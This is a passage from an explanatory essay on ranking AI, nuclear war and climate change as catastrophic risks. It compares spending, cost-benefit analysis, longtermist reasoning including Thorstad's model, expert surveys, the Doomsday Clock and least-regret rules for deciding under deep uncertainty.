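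Neglectedness depends on current spending, which is hard to define. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, counted $1.9 trillion of climate finance in 2023 and expected the total to pass $2 trillion in 2024. Much of that paid for solar farms and electric cars that investors and drivers wanted anyway. The table gives rough annual amounts from estimates made since 2023.

| Danger | Philanthropy | Philanthropy and other known spending |
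|---|---|---|
| AI | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Nuclear war | $0.04 billion | $3 billion |
| Climate change | $12 billion | $2,000 billion |

The AI total leaves out safety work inside the companies, for which no reliable figure exists. Most of the nuclear total comes from American programmes to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and materials. The nuclear total excludes the roughly $100 billion a year that the nine nuclear-armed states spend on their arsenals, though their governments would say that deterrence prevents war.

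If doubling the money would solve the same share of each problem, dividing the Lancet Commission's DALYs by current spending gives the relative value of an extra dollar. If all known spending counts, an extra dollar is eleven times as valuable for AI as for nuclear war. If only philanthropy counts, it is more than twice as valuable for nuclear war as for AI, mainly because the MacArthur Foundation, once the largest private funder of nuclear security, has left the field. If AI companies spend $3 billion a year on safety and this is added to all known spending, the values for AI and nuclear war are almost equal.

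Climate change comes last by a factor of more than 600 in each case, which is a reason to doubt the assumption about doubling. Engineers know how to cut emissions, but nobody knows whether twice as much AI safety research would prevent a loss of control. A problem may also attract little money because nobody has found a good way to spend it. The method is useful only if someone can estimate what the extra money would achieve, and for AI that is probably the least certain of the three factors.

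The ranking also depends on who is spending. A foundation that pays for campaigns might reasonably compare its spending only with that of other foundations, because government money often can't pay for the same work. A finance minister should count all spending, public and private. The two could therefore use the same method and the same DALYs and still reasonably prioritize different risks.

### What governments should pay to protect people alive today

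Governments usually use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on safety. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use figures of roughly that size.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply this reasoning in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that, for less than $400 billion, the US government could reduce the threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear war enough to cut the risk of existential catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If such a catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, that reduction would save 340,000 lives on average. Valuing each life at $10 million, the benefit is $3.4 trillion, more than eight times the cost.

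This calculation ignores foreigners and people not yet born. The package would need to cut the risk by only about 0.012 percentage points to break even, so the calculation could be far off and still support the spending. But nobody has shown that the package would cut the risk by that much, and its effect on AI risk would be especially hard to judge.

Shulman and Thornley think people who care about the distant future should campaign for this ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because it justifies much more spending than governments approve. A government that gave full weight to all future generations might demand enormous sacrifices from its present citizens, and voters would reject them. Citizens might still agree to pay a little extra for the sake of future people, for example to build shelters that would help humanity recover from a catastrophe.

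Jones (2025) makes a similar calculation for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the US economy produces per head in a year. Spread over 20 years, that sum would justify spending more than 5% of national income annually. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its income to deal with a roughly 0.3% risk of death.

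Those figures are the value of removing the whole risk. If the money removed only a tenth of it, each person should pay $500 a year instead of $5,000. Jones includes partial removal in a fuller model and finds that spending at least 1% of national income is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even when future generations are given no weight. For the United States, 1% is over $300 billion a year, about a thousand times the world's known spending on AI safety outside the AI companies.

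Climate change often ranks higher in cost-benefit analysis than in a count of health loss, because economists also count damage to farms, buildings and trade. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each extra tonne of carbon dioxide does $190 of harm worldwide. The world emits about 42 billion tonnes a year, so another year of emissions costs about $8 trillion.

The cost of another year with AI and nuclear weapons can be estimated on similar terms. The table spreads the tournament's risks evenly until 2100 and again assumes that catastrophes short of extinction kill 30% of people. It values a life at $1.6 million, the American figure adjusted to the world's average income.

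| Whose probabilities | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | $9.6 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $8.0 trillion |
| Superforecasters | $1.5 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $8.0 trillion |

Climate change ranks second using the specialists' probabilities and first using the superforecasters'. The comparison makes climate change look worse relative to the other risks, because the EPA's price includes economic losses and harm to people not yet born, while the other figures count only deaths among people alive now. The price is also disputed. During Trump's first term, the agency counted only harm to the United States and gave less weight to future harm, which produced figures of $1 to $7 a tonne. At $7, another year of emissions would cost about $0.3 trillion, and climate change would rank last in both rows.

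Cost-benefit analysis is also harder when several catastrophes are possible. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show that a society can't judge very expensive projects one at a time. Paying to prevent one catastrophe leaves people poorer, so paying to prevent the next is a greater sacrifice. Preventing either of two catastrophes may therefore be worthwhile even if preventing both is not. This hardly matters at today's spending on AI or nuclear security, but it would if governments followed Jones's advice and spent as heavily on several other dangers.

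### Counting everyone who might ever live

For someone who counts future generations equally, a catastrophe that ends humanity is far worse than one that people survive. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) uses a conservative estimate that 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) people could still live on Earth. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average. On this view, almost any difference in the chance of extinction would outweigh all the DALYs that climate change could cause this century.

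Ord estimates that AI is 100 times as likely as either nuclear war or climate change to cause an existential catastrophe. The gap between AI and nuclear war would narrow if a nuclear war that people survived could still permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The tournament's nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%. If one in eight such catastrophes had that effect, the existential risk from nuclear war would be 1%, which is ten times Ord's estimate for nuclear war but a tenth of his estimate for AI.

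The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) disputes the enormous value that this argument puts on preventing extinction. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, he points out that saving humanity this century is worth less if something else will probably destroy it soon afterwards. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century and each century that humanity survives is worth v. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

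v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for the centuries after it, which add up to v/r. The gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk r cancels out. If it is 20% a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, but the survivors' expected future is worth 5v, including this century. If it is 1%, the same cut raises the chance of survival by 0.1 points, but the expected future is worth 100v. The gain is 0.1v in both cases. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one century of human life.

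Believing that extinction is very likely is therefore not enough to show that preventing it has astronomical value. If later centuries are worth more than earlier ones, a higher risk makes prevention less valuable. For example, if successive centuries are worth v, 2v, 3v and so on, the gain is f × v/r. With f = 0.1, that is 0.5v at a risk of 20% and 10v at a risk of 1%.

Thorstad's result lowers the value of reducing existential risk, but that value is still large. A century of life for 8.2 billion people is 820 billion years, so cutting the total risk by 1% would be worth about 8 billion years of life. The result also doesn't change the order of the existential risks. If AI accounts for most of the total, halving the AI risk reduces the total more than halving any other risk would. But the result does change how existential risks compare with other harms, because the suffering of people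 alive today is no longer negligible beside the size of the future.

### Why a temporary danger changes the answer

The calculation changes if humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period that will end. Suppose the risk is r this century and falls to a much lower level, s, in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v/s instead of v/r, and the gain from cutting the risk by a fraction f is

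f × r × v/s

With r at 20%, s at 0.1% and f at a tenth, the gain is 20v, 200 times as large as before. The future is now so long that a small increase in the chance of reaching it is worth a great deal, and the same percentage cut in this century's risk is worth more when that risk is higher.

However, the gain is large only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. If the risk stays at 20% for ten centuries before it falls, the gain drops to 2.8v, because humanity probably won't reach the safe period. If it stays there for twenty centuries, the gain is about 0.4v. With a later risk of 1% a century instead of 0.1%, the gain is only 2v even if the danger ends after this century.

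People have suggested several reasons why the risk might fall. Settlements on other planets could survive a disaster on Earth, though they might not protect anyone from a hostile superintelligence. Aschenbrenner argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) that richer societies would spend more on safety, so risk would rise and then decline. Others expect well-controlled superintelligence to protect humanity from all other risks. That would require something like the lasting institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, so the largest estimates of what is at stake may depend on a benign form of lock-in.

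Forecasts only weakly support the idea that the dangerous period will be short. The LEAP experts' estimates imply that, with rapid AI progress, the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe halves after 2050 to about 0.1%, which is still almost 10% a century. The forecasts don't rule out a much safer world later, because they end in 2100 and cover catastrophes that need not cause extinction. But anyone who ranks AI first because of the astronomical value of the future also needs a reason to expect that safer world.

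### Surveys and the Doomsday Clock

Each year the World Economic Forum asks more than a thousand experts to rate how severe various risks will be. In its 2026 report, the adverse effects of AI ranked 30th of 33 over the next two years but fifth over the next ten. Extreme weather ranked first over ten years, and nuclear weapons were outside the top ten. HIFA's *The Lancet Commission on rethinking misinformation, health, and human security* (2026) notes that misinformation ranked above extreme weather and armed conflict in the short term.

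Survey respondents rate how severe each risk is, but they don't estimate the probability of a defined catastrophe. Misinformation can outrank war because people see it every day, even if no one expects it to kill more people. The results show what leaders worry about and could help explain which problems get money, but they can't measure expected loss.

Experts convened by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, an American magazine, set the Doomsday Clock to show how close they think the world is to catastrophe, which midnight represents. In January 2023 they set it to 90 seconds to midnight as the danger of nuclear war grew, according to *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War* (Abbasi, Ali and colleagues, 2023). By January 2026 it stood at 85 seconds. The clock can't rank nuclear weapons, climate change, AI and biological threats because the experts consider them together.

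The Doomsday Clock is meant to get attention, and it has been very successful at that, but it doesn't measure probability. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis, which ended before the experts who set the clock could respond, and nobody has defined what a change of five seconds means.

### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to every method here that needs a probability for AI catastrophe, and the record of such estimates gives their objection some support. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 estimates of existential and similar hazards and found no single best way to produce them. In one case, two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

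Methods for deep uncertainty are meant for choosing a policy without settling on one set of probabilities. One approach is to test each policy against many possible futures and pick a policy that does reasonably well in most of them. Other approaches use a fixed rule. Suppose AI is either dangerous or harmless, and a government can divide a budget between AI and nuclear security. Spending everything on AI would prevent 10 units of harm if AI is dangerous and none if it is harmless. Spending everything on nuclear security would prevent 3 units either way.

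A government that wanted the best guaranteed result would spend everything on nuclear security, which always prevents 3 units. A government that wanted to limit its regret, meaning the gap between what it achieved and what it could have achieved, would split its spending. If it spent everything on nuclear security and AI proved dangerous, its regret would be 7 units. If it spent everything on AI and AI proved harmless, its regret would be 3. Spending 70% on AI and 30% on nuclear security would limit its regret to 2.1 units in either case.

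These rules don't require probabilities, but someone still has to judge which futures to include and how much each policy would achieve in them. For example, if AI spending could prevent at most 4 units instead of 10, a government following the least-regret rule would put only a quarter of the budget into AI.

### The order under each method

The table uses the figures and assumptions above. The cost-benefit row compares the cost of another year of each danger. The regret row uses the invented budget, which leaves out climate change.

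| Method | First | Second | Third | What would change the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable health loss, Lancet Commission | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change | Using the superforecasters' probabilities and a 30% death toll puts nuclear war first |
| Importance, tractability and neglectedness, all known spending | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change | Counting only philanthropy puts nuclear war first |
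| Cost-benefit analysis, specialists' probabilities | AI | Climate change | Nuclear war | The superforecasters' probabilities put climate change first and AI last |
| Future generations, Ord's probabilities | AI | Nuclear war and climate change, level | – | An AI risk of about 0.1% makes all three level |
| World Economic Forum survey, ten years | Climate change | AI | Nuclear weapons | AI falls to 30th of all risks over two years |
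| Doomsday Clock | No order | – | – | The clock combines all three |
| Least regret, invented budget | AI | Nuclear war | – | Seeking the best guaranteed result puts nuclear war first |
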